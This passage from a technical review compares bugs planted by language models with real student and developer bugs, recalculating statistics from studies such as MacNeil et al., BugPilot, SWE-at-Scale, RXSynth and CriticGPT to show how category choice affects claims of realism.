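| Mismatched brackets or quotation marks | 33.1 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
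| Wrong arguments in a method call | 19.4 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Missing return statement | 14.3 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| `=` instead of `==` | 7.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| Ignored return value | 5.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| `==` used to compare strings | 5.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Stray semicolon after `if`, `for` or `while` | 2.1 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| The other 11 types | 13.8 | 6.4 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| Outside the scheme | not counted | 9.6 | 6.4 | 68.8 |
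| No bug planted | – | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

With the open prompt, 68.8% of the outputs had bugs outside the scheme. The largest groups were logic errors, such as counting 1 as a prime number, and off-by-one errors, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0. A few bugs seemed unlikely to come from a student, such as an `if` statement with nothing between its brackets.

The list alone reduced the share of bugs outside the scheme to 6.4%. Adding the frequencies brought some, but not all, types closer to the students' shares. Mismatched brackets were still about half as common as among students, and stray semicolons were almost four times as common.

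### Three classes or eighteen types

MacNeil and colleagues used a chi-square test to compare the distribution of errors from each prompt with the students'. The difference was not significant when GPT-4 had the frequencies (chi-square 0.18, p = 0.91), but it was significant for the list-only prompt (chi-square 8.7) and the open prompt (chi-square 17.7). They concluded that a model given the frequencies can produce realistic distributions of errors.

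A chi-square of 0.18 gives a p-value of 0.91 only with two degrees of freedom, which means three categories, so the test apparently compared the three broad classes, not the 18 types. A recalculation from the published table supports this. Leaving out the bugs outside the scheme and treating the percentages in the three classes as counts also gives 0.18. The same calculation gives 8.3 and 16.6 for the other two prompts, close to the published values.

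How closely GPT-4's bugs match the students' depends on the choice of categories. When GPT-4 was given the frequencies, 111 of its bugs fit the scheme. Of these, 46.8% were syntax errors, 21.6% type errors and 31.5% other semantic errors, compared with 48.6%, 20.1% and 31.4% for the students. The total variation distance is about 0.02, less than the 0.05 that chance alone would produce on average with 111 bugs. When the same bugs are sorted into the 18 types, the distance is about 0.25, compared with roughly 0.12 from chance.

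Most of the difference between GPT-4's bugs and the students' disappears when all syntax errors are counted as one class. As a share of the bugs covered by the scheme, GPT-4 planted 13 percentage points fewer mismatched brackets than students produced, but 8 points more confusions of `=` with `==` and 7 points more stray semicolons. These differences nearly cancel. Merging categories can never increase the distance, as proved earlier, but a reduction of more than 90%, as seen here, is unusual.

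Testing the 18 types for significance is harder because, with only 111 bugs, 12 types have expected counts below five. Merging those 12 leaves seven classes, all with expected counts above five, and gives a chi-square of about 22.6 with six degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.001. The p-value is only approximate because GPT-4 produced the bugs in batches of five, so they are not fully independent. Still, seven classes are enough to show a clear difference where the earlier result was "no significant difference".

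Here are the total variation distances for all three prompts, again calculated from the published table and leaving out outputs with no bug:

| Prompt | 3 classes | 18 types | 3 classes and "outside" | 18 types and "outside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and frequencies | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| List only | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Open | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The prompts rank in the same order in every column, so the finding that guidance helps holds at every granularity. The best prompt's distribution is realistic in some columns but not in others.

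### Why the residual category has to stay

Leaving out the bugs that fit no category greatly reduces the measured distance between the open prompt's bugs and the students' bugs. Over three classes, the distance is 0.17, only slightly more than for the list-only prompt. When the bugs outside the scheme are included, it is 0.71.

Leaving out the unlisted bugs also weakens the test. Only 35 of the open prompt's bugs fit the scheme. When the broad-class comparison uses these counts instead of percentages, it gives a chi-square of 5.8 and a p-value of 0.055. The open prompt would have passed as "not significantly different" even though most of its bugs were unlisted, largely because so few were left to test.

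But 0.71 isn't a fair measure of the gap either, because nobody counted the students' mistakes outside the scheme and the figure treats them as zero. *Blackbox* (Brown, Kölling and colleagues, 2014) reported the most frequent compiler errors in an earlier sample from BlueJ users. The most common, at 17.7%, was an unknown variable, which is not among the 18 types. Undeclared or uninitialised variables made up 7.2% of the open prompt's outputs and count there as outside the scheme. Students also make logic and off-by-one errors, most of which the compiler accepts and the search program didn't look for.

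So the 68.8% is the share of bugs missing from a particular list, and some of those bugs are ordinary student mistakes. To find out how many, the coders would have had to label a sample of real student programs as well, using the same 18 types and residual category. That would also have fixed another mismatch, since a program labelled the natural errors while people labelled the planted ones.

### Off-by-one errors

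MacNeil and colleagues ran a second study because the tasks in the first didn't match. A program without a loop, for example, is unlikely to have an off-by-one error. In the second study, they took the natural frequencies from Rigby and colleagues, who had analysed more than 22,000 submissions by 900 students to the same four problems in C. All four involve looping through an array, a numbered list of values that starts at position 0. The four possible off-by-one errors are running past the end, starting before the beginning, skipping the first element and skipping the last.

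GPT-4 again got three prompts, but even the open one asked for off-by-one errors. Kappa between the two coders was 0.81. The results in percent were:

| Type of bug | Students | GPT-4, list and frequencies | GPT-4, list only | GPT-4, open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs past the end | 64.6 | 30 | 21 | 20 |
| Skips the first element | 20.9 | 21 | 21 | 13 |
| Skips the last element | 7.5 | 19 | 21 | 0 |
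| Starts before the beginning | 6.9 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| Two of these at once | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Outside the scheme | 0 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| No bug planted | – | 1 | 5 | 3 |

All three distributions differed significantly from the students', including the one from the prompt with frequencies (chi-square 69.9). The first study's apparent success did not recur with matched tasks and a test on the narrow types.

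Here too, the comparison depends on whether the residual category is included. With the last two kinds of bug included, the total variation distance is 0.34 for the prompt with frequencies and 0.59 for the open prompt. Over the four types alone, the distances are 0.32 and 0.34, so the frequencies seem to have made almost no difference. Chi-square is even more misleading, since it is lower for the open prompt (76.4) than for the list-only prompt (115.7). This is apparently because the open prompt had fewer bugs in the four categories.

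Many of the bugs outside the scheme were off by one in a looser sense. In one, the program counted correctly and then returned `count-1`. A student could well make that mistake, but Rigby's categories cover only loops over arrays.

GPT-4 did not match the bug frequencies given in its prompt. MacNeil and colleagues describe a bias that amplifies some uncommon bugs, but the batches of five may be a simpler explanation. If the five bugs in each batch are all of different types, no type can exceed 20% of the total. In the first study, the most common type under the prompt with frequencies made up 19.2% of the bugs, although the prompt put mismatched brackets at about a third. In the second, the list-only prompt produced 20% or 21% of each type, about what one of each per batch would give. This is a guess, but it fits the figures well.

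If this is right, the remedy is to have a program draw the type at random and then ask the model for one bug of that type. MacNeil and colleagues similarly suggest that a chatbot could run code to draw the types. The weighted generator in *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* comes much closer to its target, but it still plants too few bugs that involve the cut command and too many wrong predicate names (12.7% of its bugs against 9.4% of the students'). This may be partly because every program contains names to change, but a rule can only remove a cut from a program that has one.

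The researchers gave the generator the frequencies of student bugs and then compared its output with those same frequencies. A match therefore shows that the generator can reproduce frequencies it is given, but not that it would produce the right mix for a new course whose frequencies nobody has measured.

### Choosing the granularity

The right number of categories depends on what the planted bugs are for, so 18 classes are not always better than three. With fine enough categories, any two sets of bugs will differ, and each category will contain too few bugs to measure.

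**To predict how well a critic will do**, the categories should separate bugs that differ in how easy they are to find. The broad syntax class does this badly. Altadmri and Brown measured how long each mistake stayed in a student's code. The median was 17 seconds for mismatched brackets and 401 seconds for a stray semicolon, as in this invented example:

```java
if (score > 100);
    score = 100;
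```

The semicolon ends the `if` statement, so the second line always runs and every score becomes 100. The compiler accepts this but rejects a missing bracket. A planted set that replaces missing brackets with stray semicolons has the same share of syntax errors but tests something quite different.

Four of the 18 types cause no compiler error: the stray semicolon, the ignored return value, `==` between strings and `&` in place of `&&`. They make up 13% of the student mistakes. Among GPT-4's bugs inside the scheme, they make up 18% when it was given the frequencies and 28% when it was given only the list. Sorting the bugs by whether the compiler reports them gives larger distances (0.05 and 0.15) than the three broad classes do (0.02 and 0.13), even though it uses only two categories, so which types are grouped together can matter more than the number of categories. This doesn't contradict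 the proof about merging, because the two categories aren't formed by merging the three classes.

Narrow types matter most for training a critic or building exercises, because a missing type can't be learned or practised. Eight of the 18 types never occur under the prompt with frequencies, and they account for about 7% of student mistakes. A comparison of the three broad classes doesn't reveal this gap, because all three occur. A teacher may also want rare types to be more common than they are in real life, in which case matching the real frequencies isn't the goal.

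Broad classes can be enough for a first comparison of planting methods. They correctly showed that the list helped and that the frequencies helped further.

The sample size and the reliability of the labels limit how fine the categories can be. Getting expected counts of at least five for 14 of the 18 types would take a little over 700 planted bugs. The other four are so rare that they have to be merged with other types, preferably ones with similar consequences. A kappa of 0.92 suggests that the coders could tell the 18 types apart, so unreliable labels were not a reason to merge any of them here.

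Researchers should choose the categories before they see the results, or they can keep merging them until the difference disappears. It is better still to report the distance at two or three levels, with the noise floor for each, so readers can see whether a match depends on the level.

Generated bugs can also be compared with real ones student by student, which is a finer level than the type of bug. *KASER* (2026), which describes a simulator of student code, points out that matching the errors of individual students is harder than matching those of a whole population. Software that tutors one person at a time may need to match the individual student's errors.

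### Comparing failed tests instead of bug types

Four of the same researchers avoided labelling in a follow-up. In *LLM-itation is the Sincerest Form of Data*, Leinonen, MacNeil and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write 1,500 faulty solutions to 20 exercises in C and Dart. They compared how often these solutions and real faulty submissions passed each test. One of the three prompts gave GPT-4o the tests and how often students had failed each one.

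For Dart, none of the prompts produced a significant difference (p = 0.83). For C, only the prompt with failure frequencies produced no significant difference (p = 0.07), which the researchers took as a sign of good synthetic data. But real and planted pass rates on the same exercise differed by an average of 11 to 14 percentage points for Dart and 19 to 22 for C. For C, the average gap was slightly larger with the failure-frequency prompt (21.1 points) than with the plain prompt (19.3 points), even though the plain prompt produced a significant difference.

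The statistical test pooled all 200 C tests, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel, much as they did within the syntax class. In an exercise about share prices, students' faulty programs passed 55% of tests on average and GPT-4o's passed 20%. In one about adding 1 to a very long number, the students' programs passed 40% and GPT-4o's passed 73%. Averaged over all ten C exercises, the two pass rates differed by only about 9 points. Most Dart exercises had only two or three tests, so the comparison there had little chance of detecting a difference.

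Failed tests also show only a bug's symptoms, so two unrelated bugs can cause the same tests to fail. Leinonen and colleagues say that they did not look at the actual bugs.

### Simulated Java errors in 2026

*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 37 exercises from an introductory Java course. Annotators labelled the types of both the models' bugs and the students' bugs. The programs had to compile and still be wrong, so every bug was a logical error. The researchers prompted the models for exactly one such error per program.

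The researchers first measured how many changes it would take to turn each planted program into the most similar student program. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 came closest, with an average distance of about 16 when the model criticised and revised its own bugs. GPT-5's distance was at least 81 under every prompt, so newer or stronger models did not always produce more student-like code. Distances were larger on exercises that students had submitted more often, which the researchers took as a sign of difficulty. The measure does not show whether the types of bug occur in the right proportions. A model that planted the same common student bug every time would score very well, because each copy would closely match some student's program.

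For that, two annotators sorted 205 student programs and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 into eight categories without knowing where each came from. Both sets had about six programs per exercise, which keeps the tasks the same. They had agreed on the rules in a pilot of 43 programs, but only one person labelled each program in the main set, so it has no agreement figure. The shares in percent were:

| Category | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
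|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9 | 46.4 |
| Boundary or special case | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Misunderstood task or algorithm | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Wrong use of a built-in method | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Variable scope | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Type | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Infinite loop | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Other | 28.3 | 7.1 |

The total variation distance calculated from the published figures is about 0.34, against a noise floor of roughly 0.09. Without the "other" category it would be 0.23, so comparing only the named categories would miss about a third of the distance.

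The "Other" category contained programs whose whole approach was wrong and programs with several faults. The prompt asked for exactly one error, which largely rules out programs with several faults, so some of this gap comes from the prompt rather than the model's limitations. Keramati and colleagues describe the model as an idealised novice, good for isolating single misconceptions but less faithful to messy, real student work.

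The paper also calls the planted errors "functionally indistinguishable" from real ones, based on how the programs looked to annotators. They took 83.7% of the planted programs for student work and rated them more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5). The paper doesn't report how often they recognised real student programs, and the 83.7% means little if they answered "student" nearly every time. Programs also scored higher on the plausibility scale if they showed a single clear misconception, which is what the model had to produce. The planted bugs looked realistic individually, but the mix of bug types across the whole set did not match that of real student bugs.

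### Human and planted bugs in the same program

Unlike the student studies, *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) combines human and planted bugs in the same program. It started with 3,043 faulty solutions that people wrote for programming contests and 1,361 corrected ones. GPT-5 and the smaller model OpenAI-oss-20b each added one bug to every program, producing 8,808 programs with a planted bug, of which 6,086 also contain the original human bug.

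The models had to choose each bug from five classes (input and output, variables and data, conditions, loops, and functions) and report which one they had used. The published distribution covers only these planted bugs, so the dataset does not yet show whether the human bugs have a similar mix. Comparing the two would require labeling the human bugs with the same five classes, and preferably relabeling the planted ones too, since their labels come from the models that made them. The automatic check only confirmed that programs were free of syntax and compilation errors, so a planted "bug" that does not change the program's behavior could remain in the set.

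Five classes may again be too few, because "Conditions" would include both a reversed comparison that fails on almost every input and a forgotten special case that fails on one. A comparison would need to separate these, since the human bugs come from a collection of solutions that fail only in unusual cases.

In a small trial with 135 programs, a model repaired programs with one kind of bug, human or planted, more often than programs with both. It repaired none of the mixed programs in C++. Granger and colleagues suggest that human and planted bugs interact, for example by masking each other. But two bugs are harder to repair than one even if they don't interact. If a model fixes each bug half the time, independently, it will fully repair only a quarter of programs with two. A control group with two human bugs, or two planted ones, would show whether mixing human and planted bugs adds difficulty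 beyond that of having two bugs.

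## Software repositories: injected bugs and bugs that arise during development

Student exercises are short, so a bug and its symptom are usually close together. In a software repository, which holds all of a project's code and tests, a change to one file can break something in another. *BugPilot* compares the bugs in such repositories by type. As an alternative to planting bugs, it also gives an AI agent ordinary development work and collects any bugs the agent introduces.

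### Five sources of bugs

The comparison covers two sets based on human work and three made by machines:

- **SWE-bench Verified** contains 500 problems that users reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, with the developers' fixes. Engineers checked that each report gives enough information to solve the problem.
- **R2E-Gym** undoes changes that developers made to Python projects and keeps the cases in which a test then fails.
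- **SWE-smith** breaks working code in three ways. A rule edits it, a language model rewrites a single function, or a model reverses an earlier change to the project.
- **BugInstruct** tells an agent to insert a bug.
- **FeatAdd** tells an agent to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test fails afterwards, the result counts as a bug.

The last two are the BugPilot team's own. Both used the same agent software, model (Claude Sonnet 4) and pool of 128 repositories.

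The team calls all three machine-made sets synthetic, but only BugInstruct consists entirely of planted errors. FeatAdd bugs are semi-natural in the sense used earlier. The agent made them by mistake while trying to keep the existing functions working, but the researchers had asked it to keep changing the code until a test failed. SWE-smith is a mixture of planted and natural errors, because a model that rewrites a function may also be trying to get it right. Even R2E-Gym is not purely a set of human errors, because some of the changes its makers undid may have added a feature instead of fixing a bug, and undoing those only leaves a feature missing.

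Comparing FeatAdd with the human sets mostly tests whether a model's natural errors resemble people's, but the tasks differ. The human bugs come from 12 repositories in one set and 10 in the other, while the machine-made samples cover between 86 and 125, so a difference in error types could come from the projects rather than from how the bugs were produced. BugInstruct and FeatAdd are easier to compare with each other because they share a pool of repositories.

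### Ten categories and no "other"

The researchers pooled the bugs from all five sources. A language model, which their *BugPilot* blog post identifies as OpenAI's o3, summarised each bug and suggested possible types. It then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated this until ten categories remained:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Interface mismatch | A function stops accepting an option that other code still uses |
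| Logic or condition | A comparison is reversed or off by one |
| Input validation | The program mishandles an empty or missing value |
| Argument forwarding or inheritance | A subclass passes the wrong arguments to its parent class |
| Missing name | Code calls a function that it never imported |
| State or caching | An outdated stored value affects later calls |
| Copying and mutation | A function changes a list that its caller still needs |
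| Protocol | A reply breaks the rules of a standard such as HTTP |
| Files and resources | A program writes to a folder that doesn't exist |
| Security leak | A program sends login details to the wrong site |

In a second prompt, a model received the ten descriptions, the bug report and the patch (the code changes), with instructions to choose exactly one category.

Pooling let every source contribute categories, but the taxonomy has no catch-all category, and some of its ten categories overlap. For example, a bug that makes separate calls to a function share a default list fits both "state or caching", which covers shared state, and "copying and mutation", which covers shared defaults. The prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

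The labelling wasn't blind either. A patch that adds a whole feature is easy to recognise, which may bias the model toward certain categories. *BugPilot* gives no figure for agreement between the model and human annotators, or between two runs of the model.

The paper gives one example of a FeatAdd bug for each category except security leaks, and some of the labels are doubtful. The example for "copying and mutation" is a failing test in Pygments, a tool that colours code. The test failed because a style's colour contrast had improved, and the error message said to update the stored values. The label may be based on a copying mistake in the patch, but nothing in the bug report points to one.

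That example also suggests that some FeatAdd bugs may not be bugs. In another example, the agent added a "technology" module to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because it checked for the old list of modules. A developer who added the module on purpose would have updated the test. Type labels can't show whether a failure like this is a bug.

### An even spread and a human-like spread

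*BugPilot* charts the five distributions and reports that SWE-smith is skewed towards logic and condition bugs, while most BugInstruct bugs concern state and caching or copying and mutation. It describes FeatAdd's distribution as the most even and similar to those of R2E-Gym and SWE-bench Verified.

The description of FeatAdd contains two claims about its bugs: that the ten types are about equally common (an even spread), and that each type is about as common as it is among human bugs (a human-like spread). Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, because human bugs may be spread very unevenly across the types.

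If 40% of human bugs were logic bugs and the other nine types shared the rest equally, an even set, with 10% of each type, would have a total variation distance of 0.30 from the human set. A set with 60% logic bugs and the rest spread equally would be only 0.20 away, even though it is more skewed than the human set. If FeatAdd is more even than the human bugs, it can't have exactly the same mix of types.

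Real fixes seem to be unevenly distributed across bug types. Chen and colleagues, whose SWE-at-Scale system learns from real fixes run in reverse, labelled their training data by type, following *BugPilot*, then sampled it to balance the types as far as the data allowed. Logic and interface bugs were still the most common among the 13,407 fixes they kept, which they attribute to how common these bugs are in real fixes.

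The claim of similarity should be quantified, but *BugPilot* reports no total variation distance, divergence or significance test for the distributions. The sets are large enough for such a comparison. If ten categories were equally common, chance alone would produce a total variation distance of only about 0.07 between the 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and the 785 FeatAdd bugs that the paper describes.

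FeatAdd's mix of bug types could fairly be called human-like if it differed from each of the two human sets no more than they differ from each other. Without that measurement, the chart supports the weaker finding that FeatAdd's mix is less lopsided than those of SWE-smith and BugInstruct.

### The prompt that shaped BugInstruct

The BugPilot team attributes BugInstruct's narrow mix to the fact that the agent inserted its bugs intentionally. The prompt offers a simpler explanation. It suggests five kinds of bug:

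- changes deep inside nested data
- global variables that earlier calls have altered
- recursive functions that share changeable data
- several operations that use the same object without copying it
- functions that alter an object unexpectedly during a chain of calls.

All five involve shared or altered state, as do the two categories that dominate BugInstruct. The agent largely produced the kinds of bugs the prompt described. GPT-4 did much the same when MacNeil and colleagues gave it a list of student mistakes.

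The prompt also specifies bugs that nobody can reliably find by reading the code and that require a debugger. Developers' bugs don't have to meet this condition, and a reversed comparison, one of the most common mistakes, would be unlikely to meet it.

The contrast between BugInstruct and FeatAdd therefore doesn't isolate the effect of intention. A fairer test would be to draw a bug type at random from the distribution of human bugs and have the agent plant a bug of that type, without requiring it to be subtle. If those bugs still differed from human ones, intention would be a more likely cause.

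### Similar types, very different patches

By the size of the changes, the ranking of the sources is almost the reverse. These are averages from *BugPilot*, where tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads:

| Source | Patch length (tokens) | Files changed | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 394 | 1.2 | 66.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 353 | 2.6 | 63.5% |
| SWE-smith | 598 | 1.2 | 65.9% |
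| BugInstruct | 435 | 1.3 | 54.6% |
| FeatAdd | 4,376 | 4.2 | 41.4% |

FeatAdd patches are 11 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified and change three and a half times as many files. A program could probably distinguish most FeatAdd bugs from human ones by patch length alone. BugInstruct patches are much closer to SWE-bench Verified on both measures, although their bug types are unusual.

The FeatAdd prompt accounts for part of this because it specifies a complex edit with at least two related changes in different files. About half of the added lines are documentation, and about half of the files are new.

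Each patch in *BugPilot* contains an entire new feature, and the mistake may be a single line of it. A SWE-bench Verified patch is essentially just the repair, so the large gap in patch length doesn't prove that the mistakes in *BugPilot* are larger. A better comparison, which *BugPilot* doesn't report, would use the smallest change that makes the failing tests pass while keeping the new feature.

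FeatAdd is also the furthest from the human sets in difficulty, at least for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. (The paper calls FeatAdd bugs the hardest for all three models tested, but GPT-4o repaired 18.5% of them and only 13.4% of the BugInstruct bugs.) Some of the difficulty may come from unclear bug reports rather than subtle bugs. Engineers screened SWE-bench Verified for problems whose descriptions didn't give a solver enough information, whereas a model wrote the FeatAdd reports from the output of failed tests. The only information in one printed report is that some documentation examples fail and that imports might be to blame.

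### Do matched types lead to better training?

The researchers first trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,621 records of Claude Sonnet 4 successfully repairing bugs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They then gave copies of this model about 1,200 more records, each from a single source, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The scores are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three seeds (runs with different random choices):

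| Additional training | 32B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 41.1 |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7 | – |
| SWE-smith | 50.5 | – |
| BugInstruct | 49.9 | – |
| FeatAdd | 51.9 | 40.4 |
| FeatAdd, by reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 42.2 |

In the last row, the model practised on the bugs itself instead of imitating Claude's repairs.

Of the four bug sources, FeatAdd produced the largest training gain for the larger model. The researchers take this as a sign that its bugs match the distribution of human bugs more closely. But the same gain can't be evidence both that the distributions match and that matching them is useful, so the similarity has to be measured separately.

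The lead is also small, at 1.2 percentage points over R2E-Gym, or 6 of the 500 problems. The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of the noise. The FeatAdd model solved 64.4% of the problems at least once and 39.4% in all three runs, so its result varied on 25% of them. Each of those problems has an estimated variance of 1/3 per attempt, which makes the average over all problems 0.25/3, or 0.083. With 1,500 attempts, the standard error is √(0.083/1,500), or about 0.75 points, for one model's score and about 1.1 points for the difference between two models.

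FeatAdd's lead over R2E-Gym is therefore about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. Its 2.1-point lead over BugInstruct is slightly less than two standard errors. This calculation covers only the variation between test runs, because the three seeds apply to the testing. The results don't show how much a score would change if the researchers repeated the training.

Training the smaller model to imitate repairs of FeatAdd bugs did not improve it. Its score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%, which is within the noise, although the paper describes this as the same trend as in the larger model. Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd raised the smaller model's score by about one point.

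R2E-Gym provides a more direct test of whether matched types help. It is one of the two sets that define the human distribution, so if human-like types made better training data, it should clearly beat the skewed SWE-smith set. The gap was 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. However, the model had already trained on both sources and may have had little left to learn from either. FeatAdd had the advantage of being new to the model, but so did BugInstruct, which brought no gain, so newness alone isn't enough. FeatAdd also differed from BugInstruct in patch size, difficulty and the wording of the prompt.

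If the benefit came from the larger patches, it should appear on problems that require changes to several files. SWE-bench Verified has 40 of these. The FeatAdd model solved them in 2 of 120 attempts, and the R2E-Gym and SWE-smith models in 3 each, which is too few to support any conclusion.

A later version of *BugPilot* claims in its abstract a lead of more than 4 percentage points over models trained on existing bugs from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. Its best 32B model scores 54.6%, which is 4.7 points above the starting model. But that model also trained on about 1,000 extra records from each of the two older sources, so the gain can't be attributed to FeatAdd alone.

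The training results suggest that matching bug types may help, but they don't establish it. To test this, researchers could draw two sets of equal size from SWE-smith, one with its original mix of bug types and one with the human mix, and train a model on each. The planting method would stay the same, and researchers could also match the sets for patch size and difficulty.

### How the 2026 systems judge realism

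Later systems also aim for realistic bugs, but most of them measure something other than the match of types.

SWE-at-Scale has the better-controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues planted bugs in the same files and repository versions as the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which removes the difference between projects that complicates the *BugPilot* chart. The planted patches were also plausible in size, averaging about 19 changed lines against 14 for the real ones.

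Their main measure of realism is the engineers' preference described earlier, in which engineers chose bugs from the stronger version of the system over real bugs in 61.2% of pairs. If planted bugs were indistinguishable from real ones, engineers would choose them half the time. By that standard, the best version of SWE-smith's rewriting method, at 51.8%, is closer to a perfect imitation, although the researchers treat a higher percentage as better. A score well above 50% suggests that the planted bugs look more typical than real bugs do.

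Chen and colleagues measure the variety of bug types by entropy, the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over the shares *p* of all types. It is 0 bits if all the bugs planted in a file are of one type, and 3.3 bits if ten types are equally common. After 200 attempts per file, SWE-at-Scale reached 2.06 bits on average, against 1.22 for a SWE-smith method that asks a model to modify the code. SWE-at-Scale's figure was 0.58 after five attempts, but part of the increase between five and 200 attempts is automatic, since a handful of bugs can't cover many types.

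Entropy measures how evenly bugs are spread across types, without comparing them with human bugs. Two sets can have the same entropy even if one consists mostly of logic bugs and the other mostly of caching bugs. The researchers also show a chart of bug types next to the real distribution, but they emphasise that their system covers a more balanced range than earlier methods. This is the same inference from "even" to "realistic" as in *BugPilot*.

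Chen and colleagues also ran FeatAdd with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They rated its bugs as highly realistic, but it often failed to produce a usable one, and each took about 2.3 million tokens, compared with 17,000 for SWE-at-Scale. The reported repair rates for FeatAdd are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests a sample of only about 29 bugs. *BugPilot* anticipates FeatAdd's frequent failures, noting that the method will become less effective once models stop breaking things when they add features. The mix of bug types may also shift, because a better model won't necessarily stop making every kind of mistake at the same rate.

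*SWE-Hub* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to plant realistic bugs. Its Bug Agent looks for code that other parts of the project depend on. It picks a plausible reason for a change, such as making the code faster, and rewrites a block so that it breaks an unstated assumption elsewhere. A second agent then writes a bug report that describes the symptoms without hinting at the cause. The paper reports no comparison with real bugs, whether by type, size or human judgement.

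One relevant comparison would be the distance between the faulty code and the failing test in planted and real bugs. The number of changed files wouldn't measure this distance, because a one-line change can cause a failure in a distant part of the project. Zeng and colleagues also point out that a bug enters the data only if a test catches it. This bias affects every set in this section, so two sets can match closely in type while both lack the bugs that their projects' tests miss.

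*RXSynth* covers single Java methods instead of whole repositories, and it has the most detailed measurements of form. Claude Opus 4.7 was given one or two real bugs with their fixes and wrote new bug-fix pairs of the same kind. *RXSynth* compared 4,275 of these with the real ones on seven measures, including the number of statements, the depth of nesting and the number of tokens. All seven differences were negligible as measured by Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random planted method has a higher value than a random real one, minus the chance of the reverse.

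The reference set for that result excluded 13 unusually large real bugs. When the researchers included them, the differences in distribution became statistically significant on all seven measures, though the effect sizes stayed small. The model reproduced the length of short methods well but shrank those above about 25 statements to roughly four fifths of their size. It also left out surrounding code. For example, real methods with a null-pointer bug (the use of an object that doesn't exist) contained 0.46 type conversions on average, compared with 0.07 in methods with a planted one.

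The planted bugs in *RXSynth* differ from the real ones in type by design. Null-pointer bugs make up 51% of the 170 real pairs but only 23% of the planted ones, because the researchers set minimum and maximum numbers for each type. Across all seven types, the total variation distance between planted and real bugs, calculated from the published counts, is 0.28, compared with about 0.06 expected from chance. The planted bugs in *RXSynth* are thus close to the real ones in form but far from them in type, while FeatAdd shows the opposite pattern, if its chart is a good guide.

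Similar form didn't guarantee that models learned to recognise the bugs. The researchers trained two small models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, to tell which method in a pair was faulty. They were right on 70% and 75% of real pairs, respectively. A rule that picks the shorter method would be right on about 85%, because most repairs add code. On the 36 real pairs where the repair added no tokens, both models did no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on more than 94% of the same pairs, so the bugs were detectable. The small models had probably learned to rely mostly on the length of the code.

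## Code review: bugs planted to train and test critics

Unlike the small models in *RXSynth*, which only had to say which of two methods was faulty, a critic has to read one piece of code and explain what is wrong with it. OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT in 2024, mostly on code in which people had planted bugs by hand. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training and how the planted bugs differed from natural ones. CriticGPT was built on GPT-4 and is now outdated, but the comparison illustrates the problem that many sets of natural flaws contain only errors somebody has already noticed.

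### How contractors planted the bugs

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written in response to programming requests, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They then had an existing critic, either ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, review the code three times, and were supposed to check that it missed each bug at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

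The rule is lenient enough to pass some bugs that a critic usually finds. If the critic finds a bug with probability *r* on each independent try, the bug passes with probability 1 − *r*³, so a bug found 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate a critique, and trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

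According to the paper, the large majority of the training data came from this procedure, but its token counts suggest a smaller majority, with about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, at least when GPT-4 did the grading. The researchers suspect that contractors ranked critiques less consistently when they had no known bug to look for. If so, planted bugs were useful partly because people knew where they were, and a bug doesn't need to be realistic for that.

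### What the comparison measured

The natural set consisted of programming answers that ChatGPT's raters had marked down while pointing out a clear problem. McAleese and colleagues compared these "detected" bugs with the planted ones in two ways:

- **Difficulty.** Human reviewers more often wrote a comprehensive critique, one that missed no clear and severe problem, when the bug was a detected one. The planted bugs were therefore harder to find.
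- **Severity.** On a scale from 1 to 7, the planted bugs that reviewers caught were more severe on average.

The paper also measures agreement among contractors, but on critiques rather than bugs. They agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, nitpicked or invented a problem. When they chose between two critiques, they agreed least on critiques of ordinary low-rated answers that came without a bug description. Those answers also hadn't been screened for clear bugs, so the missing description may not explain the whole difference.

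The researchers also trained discriminators, models that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. Because the discriminators compared tampered code with good code, they could succeed by finding the bug, so this is another test of how hard the bugs are to find. To test realism, a discriminator would have to separate planted bugs from natural ones.

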